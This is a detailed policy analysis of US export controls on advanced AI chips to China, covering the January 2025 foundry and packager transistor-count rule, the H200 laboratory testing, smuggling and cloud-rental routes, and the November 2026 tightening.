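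Chinese companies could apparently keep using TSMC for chips within the transistor limit. Xiaomi launched its 3-nanometre phone processor in May 2025, almost four months after the compliance date. The chip has 19 billion transistors, well within the limit, although some of the wafers may have left TSMC before the rule applied.

The Taiwanese designers MediaTek and Realtek were on BIS's list of approved designers and could continue much as before. Smaller designers in Taiwan could use their own datasheets only if they gave foundries the information BIS wanted, which industry sources told Commercial Times raised their costs and risks. The sources also said that parts of enforcement were unclear, because these designers sell most of their chips to module makers and contract manufacturers, not directly to the United States.

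Secondhand accounts of the rule could also mislead designers. TrendForce's summary of the Commercial Times report stated that chips exported to China could not include HBM, but Note 1 contains no such ban.

### What the companies tell investors

TSMC, ASE and Amkor have discussed export controls in their annual reports, but none has reported how much this rule cost or earned it.

In April 2025, TSMC reported that the expanded controls had not materially affected its results. The presumption covers most of what TSMC sells, because the rule applies to chips at 16 nanometres or below, and those at 7 nanometres or below alone brought in 74% of its wafer revenue in the last quarter of 2024. But most of its large customers can clear their chips with a datasheet. Tom's Hardware expected only a minor effect on revenue. It estimated that China accounted for about 8% of TSMC's revenue in 2023, and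 that a good part of this came from TSMC's own factory there. TSMC's total revenue grew by 36% in dollar terms in 2025, to $122 billion, so the loss of some Chinese orders could easily go unnoticed in the total.

TSMC was less relaxed about its legal position. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that TSMC had warned investors there was "no assurance" it would be found compliant, despite its best efforts. A year later, after many months of collecting certificates, TSMC still warned that it could be in violation if a customer's product turned out to be controlled and TSMC had shipped it without the right authorisation. Companies tend to list every conceivable risk in reports to investors, but TSMC evidently does not regard a packager's signature as complete protection.

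ASE Technology Holding's *Form 20-F* for 2025 mentions US licensing of advanced computing items in general terms in its discussion of trade barriers. ASE says there that such measures add to the uncertainty of its business with the Chinese supply chain, but it does not mention being an approved packager or gaining any orders as a result. ASE is well placed to receive such orders because TSMC has designated it since 1997 as a preferred, though not exclusive, provider of packaging and testing for TSMC's chips.

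Amkor presents the controls mainly as a threat. It warns that they limit its sales to some Chinese companies, that customers may move work to competitors, and that packagers from outside the United States may be exempt. The last warning fits the January 2025 rule poorly, because that rule also covers foreign packagers if the chip is subject to US law. Amkor also reports more competition from Chinese packagers serving a "China-for-China supply chain". It says the cost of complying with all government regulations is not material.

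Amkor's customer list suggests why its new role might have little effect on its financial results. Apple provided 29.8% of its sales in 2025 and Qualcomm 11.1%. Both are approved designers, so about two-fifths of Amkor's business comes from companies whose datasheets can rebut the presumption without a transistor count.

### The industry's objections

BIS took comments on the rule until March 2025. The Semiconductor Industry Association made seven requests for exemptions, clearer definitions and broader approvals, but did not ask BIS to withdraw the presumption. It also urged BIS to publish answers to technical questions quickly.

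Its most ambitious request was to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it considered unlikely to be used to train AI models. This would have removed the paperwork for many low-risk products, but some chips that small could still meet the thresholds for control under 3A090.a. For example, a chip just under the proposed limit with the same ratio of computing power to transistors as Nvidia's H100 would have a TPP of about 1,970 and a performance density of about 19.

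Another problem is that several small dies can be combined in one package. The association seems to have anticipated this, because it offered BIS a narrower exemption that would exclude chips with HBM or an equivalent, such as a direct connection between dies. The exemption looks reasonable with that condition. The remaining small chips could pass an approved packager's count anyway, so BIS would mainly lose a second check of the finished package.

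The association also wanted relief for multi-project wafers, on which several customers share the cost of prototypes. A foundry usually makes a few hundred dies of each design this way. The association argued that these dies were unlikely to be built into a more powerful chip, because the foundry fixes each die's transistor count when it cuts the wafer. This argument is weak, because a customer can still put two dies in one package, as Huawei did with the Ascend 910C.

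The small quantities are a better argument. As a fallback, the association suggested that a customer could receive up to 600 loose dies or 10 wafers from each production run without using an approved packager. Suppose each die had a TPP of 5,900, roughly the most that an efficient chip could have while staying below 30 billion transistors:

600 × 5,900 = 3.54 million

That equals about 224 H100s, and is about an eighth of what the small-quantity exception in the January 2025 rules allowed one customer outside the embargoed countries to receive in a year. But the association proposed no annual limit, so a customer that joined a run every month could receive 12 times as much. BIS would have needed to cap the yearly total as well.

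The request about foundries' own test chips was easier to justify. A foundry makes these chips to check its manufacturing process and sends them out for packaging. As long as the packager returns them, they never reach a customer.

To solve the timing problem, the association proposed dropping the advance certificate whenever a foundry ships to an approved packager. The packager would count the transistors only once, before shipping the finished chips, so the foundry would release the wafers before anyone had committed to a transistor count. If the packager later found too many transistors, the dies would already be in its plant, possibly in China.

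None of the seven requests dealt with liability for a wrong count. A packager may rely on the foundry's figures for the manufacturing process and transistor density, and BIS did not explain how it would divide the blame if those figures were wrong. The association wanted to change which companies the fixed lists covered, but it did not oppose fixed lists as such.

Some critics of TSMC wanted tighter limits. Lennart Heim of RAND had argued that TSMC should not have made an evident AI processor for any company headquartered in China. That standard would have stopped Sophgo's order without a transistor count. BIS did not go that far in its January 2025 rule. A ban on all Chinese AI designs would be simpler to apply, but it would block weak chips that the United States does not otherwise restrict and send more work to SMIC.

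In a press release issued before the comments came in, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defended its rule as a way to "close loopholes" and keep the controls effective. When BIS next amended Note 1, in April 2026, it did not respond to the comments or grant any of the association's requests.

### More time for authorized designers

BIS's April 2026 amendment changed only the deadline for authorized designers to apply for approved status, moving it from 13 April to 31 December 2026. The change took effect on 7 April, six days before the old deadline. BIS said that companies needed more time to apply and that it needed more time to process the applications.

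The extension also postponed a possible increase in work for approved packagers. Under the original dates, a designer that applied on 13 April 2026 would have lost its authorized status on 10 October unless BIS had approved it by then. Without that status, it would have needed a transistor count from its packager or foundry, as Chinese designers did. Under the new deadline, a designer that applies on the last day keeps its status until 29 June 2027.

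BIS estimated that the extension would bring 75 more requests for advisory opinions, which designers use to apply for approval, and 20 more approved designers. It did not explain the gap. Some of the requests may have been for other purposes, so BIS did not necessarily expect to reject most applicants.

BIS's estimates of the paperwork are hard to believe. It estimated 38 hours for the 75 requests, about half an hour each, although an applicant has to describe its owners, its government ties and the chips it plans to make. It estimated 385 hours for the 20 approvals, the same total it had estimated in January 2025 for 1,704 submissions of a different kind, so it may have carried the number over.

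### A laboratory test for H200 exports

In January 2026, BIS introduced a different kind of check, for accelerators that everyone agrees are controlled. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some exports from the United States to China and Macau. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS named two chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes per second. The MI325X only just fits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and bandwidth of 6,000.

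The exporter must meet several conditions. For example, the total computing power of the chips it sends to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to US customers for the same product. Before each shipment leaves the United States, the exporter must also have an independent laboratory choose a sample from each batch and confirm that the chips perform no better than stated in the licence application.

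This differs from a packager's attestation in almost every respect:

| | Approved packager's attestation | Laboratory test |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the check | A listed company that packages the chip | A US-headquartered laboratory with no stake in the deal beyond its fee |
| Where | No location set | In the United States |
| What it covers | Estimated number of transistors in the package | TPP, memory bandwidth, connection speed to other chips and memory capacity |
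| What a pass allows | The foundry or packager can rebut the presumption | The exporter can ship under its licence |

The laboratory's method suits the controls better because it measures the performance that the rules limit. It would catch a chip like Google's TPU v4, which a transistor count can miss. The laboratory also has less reason to be lenient. A packager that finds too many transistors may lose a large order, while a laboratory loses at most future testing fees from the exporter.

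But a laboratory can test only a finished, working chip, and it needs suitable software to run the chip at full speed. It cannot help TSMC decide whether to release the wafers, because TSMC makes that decision months before the chip is finished. Sending samples of every phone processor and network chip covered by the presumption to the United States would also be a heavy burden. Exporters of H200s have to send the whole shipment there, even though the chips are made in Taiwan, because the more lenient policy applies only to exports from the United States.

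BIS has therefore put the more demanding check on Nvidia and AMD, two approved designers whose products are already well documented, while an unknown designer's chip can pass based on an estimate. This makes some sense because H200s are powerful and are going to China. But BIS could combine the two methods, for example by requiring a laboratory test when an unapproved designer's package contains HBM, even if the transistor count is low. Phone and laptop chips would not need the test.

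Neither a transistor count nor a performance test shows who will use a chip. For H200 exports, BIS separately requires the exporter to describe the buyer's security and customer checks and to list any intended remote users in China and several other countries. A packager attesting to a transistor count under Note 1 does not have to provide similar information.

### No public case against a packager

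No packager is publicly known to have been penalized, charged or stripped of its approval under the January 2025 rule. This is weak evidence that packagers have followed the rule, because export cases often take years. Seagate shipped products to Huawei in 2020 and 2021 and settled in 2023. The penalty case against TSMC was still unresolved in late 2026.

BIS also receives little routine information that would expose a false count. The foundries' quarterly reports do not cover Chinese designers, and packagers do not file any. When an approved packager clears a Chinese designer's chip, the certificate can stay in the companies' files unless BIS asks for it. Officials might learn of a false certificate only if an employee came forward or someone took apart the finished product, as TechInsights did with Huawei's accelerator.

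## Routes to China that the packaging check left open

An accurate transistor count can keep a foundry from supplying an AI chip that its designer has misdescribed. But Chinese companies also get computing power without misleading a foundry, by buying smuggled Nvidia servers, renting processors in other countries or using accelerators made in China. Researchers compare the amounts in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same computing power.

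### Finished chips diverted after packaging

The presumption that a chip falls under 3A090.a changes nothing for an Nvidia accelerator, because its datasheet specifications already meet that classification. After the chip leaves the packager, it may be sold several times before it reaches China, and the packager sees none of those sales.

The largest prosecution concerns servers believed to come from Super Micro Computer, a Californian manufacturer. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the company, a manager in Taiwan and a contractor with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of technology to China, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The contractor pleaded guilty in October. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the co-founder has pleaded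 not guilty and the manager is still at large. Prosecutors have not charged the company.

On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of a computer company near Los Angeles on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the servers went through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024 (Kovar, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, 2026). Other cases are much smaller. Prosecutors in a Florida case told the court that 400 A100s reached China, but officers stopped two further attempts involving H100s and H200s, according to Fortune (2026). Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips entered China.

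Journalists have raised similar questions about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, though no court has found that it smuggled anything. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, been in storage or been missing from the inventory. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (November 2026) reported that two Chinese firms had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder, though this does not establish that the chips came from Megaspeed.

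#### How many chips smugglers have moved

The research institute Epoch AI has published the most detailed estimate of chip smuggling into China. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total computing power, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimates that about 159,000 were smuggled in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025.

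The institute estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. It first added up publicly alleged diversions, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. Separately, it multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by the volume each might handle, which gave about 700,000.

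The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for 89% of the alleged H100-equivalents in the first calculation, with 141,000 and 111,000 respectively. The Super Micro indictment explicitly puts only $510 million worth of servers in China, although prosecutors also allege that most of the buyer's orders ended up there. Epoch AI treated the two cases as separate, but on 8 December 2026 prosecutors alleged that the Super Micro defendants had diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers (Justice Department, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). If some of the same chips appear in both cases, the starting figure is too high.

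The share of smuggling that becomes known is even less certain. Epoch AI assumed a median of 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. That research may be a poor guide to chip smuggling, but nobody has a better estimate.

Two earlier estimates are similar to Epoch AI's. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS (2025) based this partly on listings in Chinese online marketplaces and described that data as "patchy and likely unreliable". An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. The agreement between the three estimates is less reassuring because they aren't independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed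 the CNAS assumptions about sellers.

Trade records confirm the pattern but show only a small part of it. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 diverted shipments, worth $13.4 million in total, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. It analysed six months of government records and counted only chips named in them, so it considers its total an underestimate.

Defenders of the foundry rule can fairly say that BIS never designed it to stop finished Nvidia servers, which other controls should catch. Those controls at least raise the price. In two cases that Epoch AI lists, smugglers resold chips for about 1.3 and 2 times their original cost. But in the Los Angeles case, the declared destinations did not need a licence at the time, so the paperwork appeared valid when the servers left the United States. BIS addressed that weakness in November 2026 by introducing a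 licence requirement for Malaysia and Singapore, though buyers can still lie about where the servers will end up.

### Chinese ownership that the tests miss

BIS considers where a company and its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of owners, are headquartered. Suppose a chip designer headquartered in Japan belongs to a holding company in the Cayman Islands, which belongs to a company in Shenzhen. Japan is an acceptable location, but the designer cannot be an authorized designer because its ultimate parent is Chinese.

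The parent test works only if the foundry can discover the parent, and it does not cover every form of influence. If the Shenzhen company owned 30% of the designer and the designer's Japanese founders owned the rest, the designer would probably have no Chinese parent. A Chinese customer might also pay for the design and take all the chips without owning any shares.

The packager is unlikely to uncover a chip designer's hidden owner. If the foundry accepts the designer as authorized, the packager has nothing to certify. Even when it counts the transistors, it does not have to establish who owns the designer.

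There is good evidence that ownership is hard to trace among buyers of finished chips. C4ADS described Megaspeed, which had imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, as having a "web of ultimate beneficial owners" that may have ties to China. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identified two Chinese-owned Nvidia customers in California. One of them, RiCloud AI, is on Nvidia's list of preferred partners, and Nvidia classifies its sales to the company as domestic, according to Faisal's *CBS Investigation* (2026). A sale inside the United States is not an export, so the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad does not apply to it.

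Much less is known about foundry customers. Two of the 16 companies that BIS put on the Entity List with Sophgo were listed under Singapore, which suggests officials were worried about designers outside China. But nobody has published an estimate of how many chips such companies ordered from foundries, and any chips they bought from Nvidia may already be counted in the smuggling figures.

#### The Affiliates Rule and its suspension

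In September 2025, BIS issued a broader ownership test, usually called the Affiliates Rule. It applies to companies that are at least 50% owned by one or more companies on the Entity List or certain other US restricted-party lists. Such a company faces the same licence requirements as its listed owners, even if it is not listed itself. Ownership stakes are added together, so two listed companies holding 25% each would be enough to trigger the rule.

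The Affiliates Rule matters most for weaker chips, because a chip in 3A090.a already needs a licence if the buyer has a Chinese parent. Suppose a Thai company that is 60% owned by a Chinese firm on the Entity List orders a small controller chip from TSMC. The chip is far below the thresholds and the Thai company is not itself on the Entity List, but the rule would still require a licence because of the owner.

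The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce with China. It then extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). BIS gave no reason for the extra two months and had not yet considered the public comments on the rule. Until the suspension ends, a foundry or packager may treat the Thai company as unlisted, provided its listed owner has no part in the transaction.

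Even if the rule had been in force, it would have done little about the Sophgo order. Sophgo was not on the Entity List when TSMC made the chips, and no public report on the case has shown that Huawei owned half of Sophgo. A company can act as a proxy under a contract or an informal agreement, without selling any shares to the real customer.

A stricter ownership test would also have drawbacks. Many technology companies have some Chinese investors, so a limit of, say, 10% would block many harmless orders. An exporter can also check a 50% stake in company records more easily than it can judge who influences a business. The vetting form for authorized designers partly makes up for the weakness of the 50% test, but foundries do not have to complete it for a designer that relies on a packager's count.

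### Chips made and packaged in China

Huawei does not need an approved packager if SMIC makes its chip and a Chinese firm packages it. US law may well cover SMIC's advanced chips because SMIC uses American equipment, but BIS has little practical power to make a factory in Shanghai follow the presumption. It also cannot require the factory to hold back wafers until someone provides a certificate.

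SMIC appears to have enough production capacity for Huawei's accelerators. In 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC would be able to process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres or below at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It also forecast that Huawei's stock of TSMC dies would run out within nine months, after which Huawei would depend on Chinese production.

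A rough calculation shows how much room this leaves. Huawei's reported target for 2026 is up to 1.6 million dies. Assume sixty dies per wafer, of which only one in five works:

1.6 million ÷ (60 × 0.2) = about 133,000 wafers

That is a little over two months of SMIC's forecast capacity. SMIC also has to make phone processors and other chips on the same production lines, but it could probably make the dies even with a poor success rate.

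HBM is harder to obtain. BIS has controlled exports of it since December 2024, and the Chinese memory maker CXMT will probably not produce it in large amounts until 2027 or 2028. The Ascend 910C uses two compute dies and eight stacks of HBM, so Huawei would need 6.4 million stacks to turn all 1.6 million dies into 800,000 accelerators. With fewer stacks, it would have working dies that it could not turn into finished products.

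Estimates of China's total AI chip output vary. In March 2026, the Institute for Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, calculated that BIS's new licensing policy could allow China to buy up to one million Nvidia H200s, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could make that year. This implies domestic output of roughly 250,000 H200-equivalents. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a CNAS average of 390,000 for Huawei alone. These figures are also H100-equivalents, because the H200 calculates at the same speed as the H100 and differs mainly in its memory.

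The two estimates conflict, since the one for Huawei is larger than the one for the whole country. Both are below what Huawei's target would imply. The same forum post rates the 910C at 60% of an H100, so 800,000 of them would equal 480,000 H100s. The shortfall would make sense if memory or other problems kept Huawei from finishing as many chips as it planned.

Supporters of the controls can count some of this as a success, because Huawei has had to use a less efficient foundry and search for memory. BIS has other tools for slowing Chinese production, mainly its controls on HBM and chipmaking equipment. The packaging check can work against those controls if it pushes harmless Chinese designs from TSMC to SMIC, giving SMIC more revenue and experience. No public evidence shows that this has happened on a large scale.

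### Chips rented in other countries

A Chinese company can also use Nvidia chips without importing them. For instance, a data centre in Malaysia may buy the chips lawfully and sell access to them over the internet. The packaging check does not prevent this, because the packager has described the chip correctly, the designer is Nvidia and the chip remains at its declared address.

Until November 2026, US rules generally allowed data centre operators in permitted countries to buy advanced chips and resell access to Chinese customers, as TechSpot explained. The AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted the practice, but BIS never enforced it. How far the permission went is somewhat disputed. Morrison Foerster said that several of BIS's November 2026 statements about the legal status of earlier arrangements were "contestable".

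Renting appears to be important to China's leading AI developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes three people who said that in November 2026 Chinese companies were trying to secure more capacity abroad because they feared new US restrictions. By then, Nvidia had set its cloud partners a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). That quota still leaves room for a great deal of Chinese use.

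Nobody knows how much US computing power Chinese customers rent through the cloud. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure comes from subtracting what American AI laboratories rent from the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that US cloud companies own. It is a ceiling on what could be available, not evidence that Chinese customers use anywhere near that much. Even the lower figure is about a quarter of China's total, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts at 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

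Carnegie considers rented chips more than sufficient for training frontier models and analysing intelligence, which are among the uses that worry US officials most. The best argument for tolerating rentals is that the chips stay outside China, where the operator can cut off a customer. Some military uses, such as autonomous weapons, also need chips on site, so rentals don't serve them. Even so, BIS evidently considered rentals a serious gap, since it began requiring licences for large-scale remote access in November 2026.

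### Attestations that BIS can rarely inspect

A false or mistaken attestation would defeat the check itself, while the other routes bypass the packager. The packager relies on the foundry to report the manufacturing process and on the customer to report the planned design. It does not learn whether the customer has sent other wafers elsewhere. A powerful chip can also pass with an accurate transistor count, and an approved packager may do the work in China.

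BIS monitors foreign companies mainly through end-use checks. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, these include visits before BIS grants a licence and visits after delivery to confirm that the goods are where they should be. A chip that a packager has cleared may need no licence, so it may never prompt either kind of visit.

The staff for this work is small. According to an amendment submitted in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), BIS had 11 export control officers abroad in 2025, and its officers carried out more than 1,400 end-use checks in 60 countries in fiscal year 2024. Split among 11 officers, that would be about 127 checks each, or one every two working days. The checks covered all kinds of controlled goods, not just chips.

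BIS has been expanding. In June 2025, its head told Congress he wanted to increase the number of officers abroad from 12 to 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* reports that by the time of its fiscal year 2027 budget request, BIS had 25 and was asking for more than 65. The request would raise the agency's budget from $235 million to $450 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*.

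More visits will help only if inspectors can identify the equipment they see. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the contractor helped set up dummy servers in place of real ones that had already gone to China, and lied to a Commerce Department officer during an inspection in December 2025.

A packaging plant should be easier to inspect than a chain of server buyers, because there are only 24 approved packagers and their factories stay in one place. An inspector could compare the number of dies received with the number packaged, scrapped and returned, then open a few finished packages and count the dies. Confirming the manufacturing process would take a laboratory, but BIS could send it samples. Even 25 officers could make such visits occasionally. There is no public record of how often BIS has made them.

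### How the routes compare with the foundry route

The packaging check was a response to the nearly three million dies that TSMC is estimated to have made to Sophgo's design. If a 910C with two such dies has 60% of an H100's computing power, each die is worth 0.3 H100s:

3 million × 0.3 = 900,000 H100-equivalents

This is an upper figure, because some dies would have been faulty and Huawei needed HBM for the rest.

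| Route | H100-equivalents | Period |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC dies made to Sophgo's design | Up to 900,000 | Mainly 2023 and 2024 |
| Smuggled finished chips | 660,000 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) | Through 2025 |
| Hidden Chinese ownership | No separate estimate | |
| Production in China | About 250,000 to 390,000 | 2026 only |
| Chips rented abroad | 670,000 to 9 million | Capacity, not yearly sales |

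A single customer may have obtained more computing power from TSMC than Epoch AI's median estimate of the total smuggled through 2025. This foundry route was relatively easy to close, because very few foundries outside China can make such chips and each can refuse to ship, whereas smuggling involves many more sellers and borders.

However, the check does not reduce China's computing power by 900,000 H100-equivalents, because those dies had left TSMC before BIS wrote the rule, and TSMC had already stopped supplying Sophgo. The check can prevent another order of that size, but a company that loses such an order can turn to smuggled or rented chips. These do not fully replace the lost dies for Huawei, which wants to sell accelerators under its own name, but they may suit a Chinese AI developer just as well.

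Licensed sales, which don't require deceiving a foundry, a packager or BIS, could give China more computing power than several of these routes. The Institute for Progress thinks the January 2026 policy could allow sales of one million H200s. If Chinese companies bought them all, they would gain slightly more computing power than Huawei could have got from the Sophgo dies.

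## November 2026: The packager's route is narrowed

On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped accepting transistor counts for chips from designers in China, Malaysia, Singapore and many other countries. An approved packager can still count the transistors in such a chip, but the count no longer rebuts the presumption that the chip is a 3A090.a data-centre chip.

The change is part of BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about Chinese companies that rent AI chips in other countries. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. BIS released it three days before it took effect, whereas it had given foundries and packagers 15 days to prepare for the January 2025 rule.

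In its press release, BIS (2026) described only the controls on remote access and did not mention foundries or packagers. BIS also said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. President Trump was then starting a trip to China and was due to meet Xi Jinping on the day the rule took effect (The Korea Times, *US to curb China's access to AI chips*, 2026).

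### Who can still use a transistor count

Under the January 2025 rule, a trusted designer's datasheet could rebut the presumption, and so could a transistor count from an approved packager or from a foundry that did its own packaging. 이, writing in the Korean trade newspaper ETNews, reports that BIS has closed both counting routes if the designer, or the headquarters of its ultimate parent, is in:

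- Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, which include China and Russia; or
- Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil.

These designers are left with only the datasheet route, which is open only to approved and authorized designers. Morrison Foerster likewise describes the change as depending on where the designer is located or where its parent is headquartered.

The table applies the new rule to designers in the same country as their owners. It assumes BIS kept its 2025 definition of an authorized designer.

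| Designer's country | Designer's datasheet | Foundry's count | Approved packager's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | No | No | No |
| Malaysia or Singapore | Only if BIS approves the designer | No | No |
| India | Yes, if approved or authorized | Yes | Yes |
| Taiwan | Yes, if approved or authorized | Yes | Yes |

Because India is in Group A:5, an Indian start-up can become an authorized designer without applying to BIS first. A Chinese designer has no route left, because the location of its headquarters also prevents it from becoming an approved designer.

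The rule's effect on Israeli designers is less clear. Israel is in Group D:4, but BIS excluded it and other close partners from the licence requirement it introduced for that group in 2023. BIS's summary of the November rule describes the affected designers as those in destinations that need a licence for AI chips, which suggests that Israeli designers can still use a count. ETNews mentions no such exclusion. The answer matters to Israeli start-ups because Israel is in neither Group A:1 nor A:5, so they cannot become authorized designers.

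BIS has now excluded most of the designers that had to rely on a packager's count. Those that can still use one mostly do not need it, because their own datasheets are enough.

### BIS's reason for the change

BIS said it wanted "critical oversight" of companies in certain countries that "seek to leverage advanced semiconductor production capabilities in third countries", but it gave no example. According to 이, the concern is about Chinese investors who set up shell companies in Southeast Asia, keep each chip below the transistor limit and have the chips made in Korea or Taiwan.

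The concern is plausible because an AI chip such as Google's TPU v4 can pass even when the count is accurate. It therefore makes sense for BIS to ask for a licence application instead.

The weakness is that BIS chose the affected designers by country. The shell company's owners could open a company in Taiwan instead, hide the Chinese money behind it and pass it off as an authorized designer. The foundry would then rely on the designer's own datasheet, and no one would have to count the transistors.

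BIS partly addressed this by telling foreign foundries to check their customers for "direct or indirect ownership or control" by anyone in Macau or a D:5 country. This goes beyond identifying the ultimate parent. But BIS described the check as part of complying with the new controls on remote access, so it is unclear what a foundry must do if it finds, say, a Chinese investor with a 30% stake in a chip designer.

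### The Malaysian start-up under the new rule

The Malaysian start-up from the January 2025 examples could not become an authorized designer, but an approved packager such as ASE could clear the start-up's AI chip if it had only 20 billion transistors.

ASE's count no longer has any effect, so TSMC and ASE must both treat the chip as a 3A090.a item, and shipping it to Malaysia requires a licence. The manufacturing exception is unlikely to help, because its 2025 version covered 3A090.a chips only from approved and authorized designers. The start-up has probably also lost the exception for small quantities, which BIS created in the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster names only the manufacturing exception as having survived that rule's repeal.

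The larger version of the chip, with 35 billion transistors, failed the count under the old rule too. TSMC could have risked shipping it to Malaysia while BIS was not enforcing the licence requirement there, but the new rule removes that option.

The change also affects much simpler chips. If the start-up designed a 16-nanometre car dashboard chip with 2 billion transistors, nobody could clear it either. The start-up would have to become an approved designer, or the foundry would have to apply for a licence.

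It is less certain whether TSMC needs a licence just to hand the wafers to ASE inside Taiwan. Another Korean reporter, 이 (2026), in *젠슨황發 美반도체 수출 규제에 삼성·TSCM도 부담*, writes that foundries and packagers now need a licence to export certain advanced chips to any country if the designer is neither approved nor authorized. That would settle where a presumed chip needs a licence, which had been unclear since BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS does not mention a worldwide requirement for these chips in its summary. If there is one, the start-up cannot avoid it by having its chips delivered to Taiwan or Japan.

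### Five new licensed destinations and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS also made two changes that affect chips whose classification nobody disputes, such as Nvidia's accelerators. It now requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because it considers the risk of diversion from these countries unacceptable. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also threatened import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system for countries that tolerate evasion.

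The new requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, provided the exporter files certain reports. A packager in Taiwan therefore needs a licence to send Nvidia accelerators to a Malaysian cloud company, but not to Microsoft's data centre in Malaysia. If the packager is the exporter, it has to file the reports itself. Packagers did not have to report anything regularly under the January 2025 rule.

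The exclusion may be of little use for unfinished chips. Morrison Foerster describes it as covering American "ultimate consignees or end users". ASE and Amkor both have plants in Malaysia, but only Amkor is American, and even Amkor may not qualify because a packager usually holds the chips only until it sends them on. For chips from approved or authorized designers, the manufacturing exception is the safer choice for both companies, assuming BIS left its terms unchanged.

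The other change is the formal repeal of most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the general worldwide licence requirement for 3A090.a chips. Before the repeal, a packager that wanted to send accelerators to an Indian cloud company had to rely on BIS's promise not to enforce the rule, but now it can rely on the regulations. It still needs a licence if the buyer has a Chinese parent, or if it knows that the buyer's data centre will supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, about as much as 760 H100s.

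Repeal also restored the older licence requirements for Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. This ends lawyers' disagreement about whether BIS was enforcing the requirement for D:1 and D:4.

### TSMC and Samsung stop some shipments

TSMC told staff to halt affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometres or below unless the customer had a US licence, according to two people quoted in *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. TSMC's guidance generally limits these customers to its 28- and 40-nanometre processes, and only for chips without HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC said it would comply with the new regulations but would not comment on market rumours.

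This guidance is stricter than the presumption, which does not cover ordinary 28-nanometre chips. TSMC may be trying to avoid another case like Sophgo, since a customer could combine several older dies with HBM to make a fairly powerful accelerator. Under the guidance, staff should also look more closely at customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packagers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through companies in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and Southeast Asia. If TSMC follows the guidance, it could catch some of the front companies that BIS's list of countries misses.

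Samsung has also paused some shipments. *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026), citing the Financial Times, names two of the Chinese customers affected, Baidu's AI chip business Kunlun and TikTok's owner ByteDance. Samsung has not stopped all their chips, and it is not known how many it has held back.

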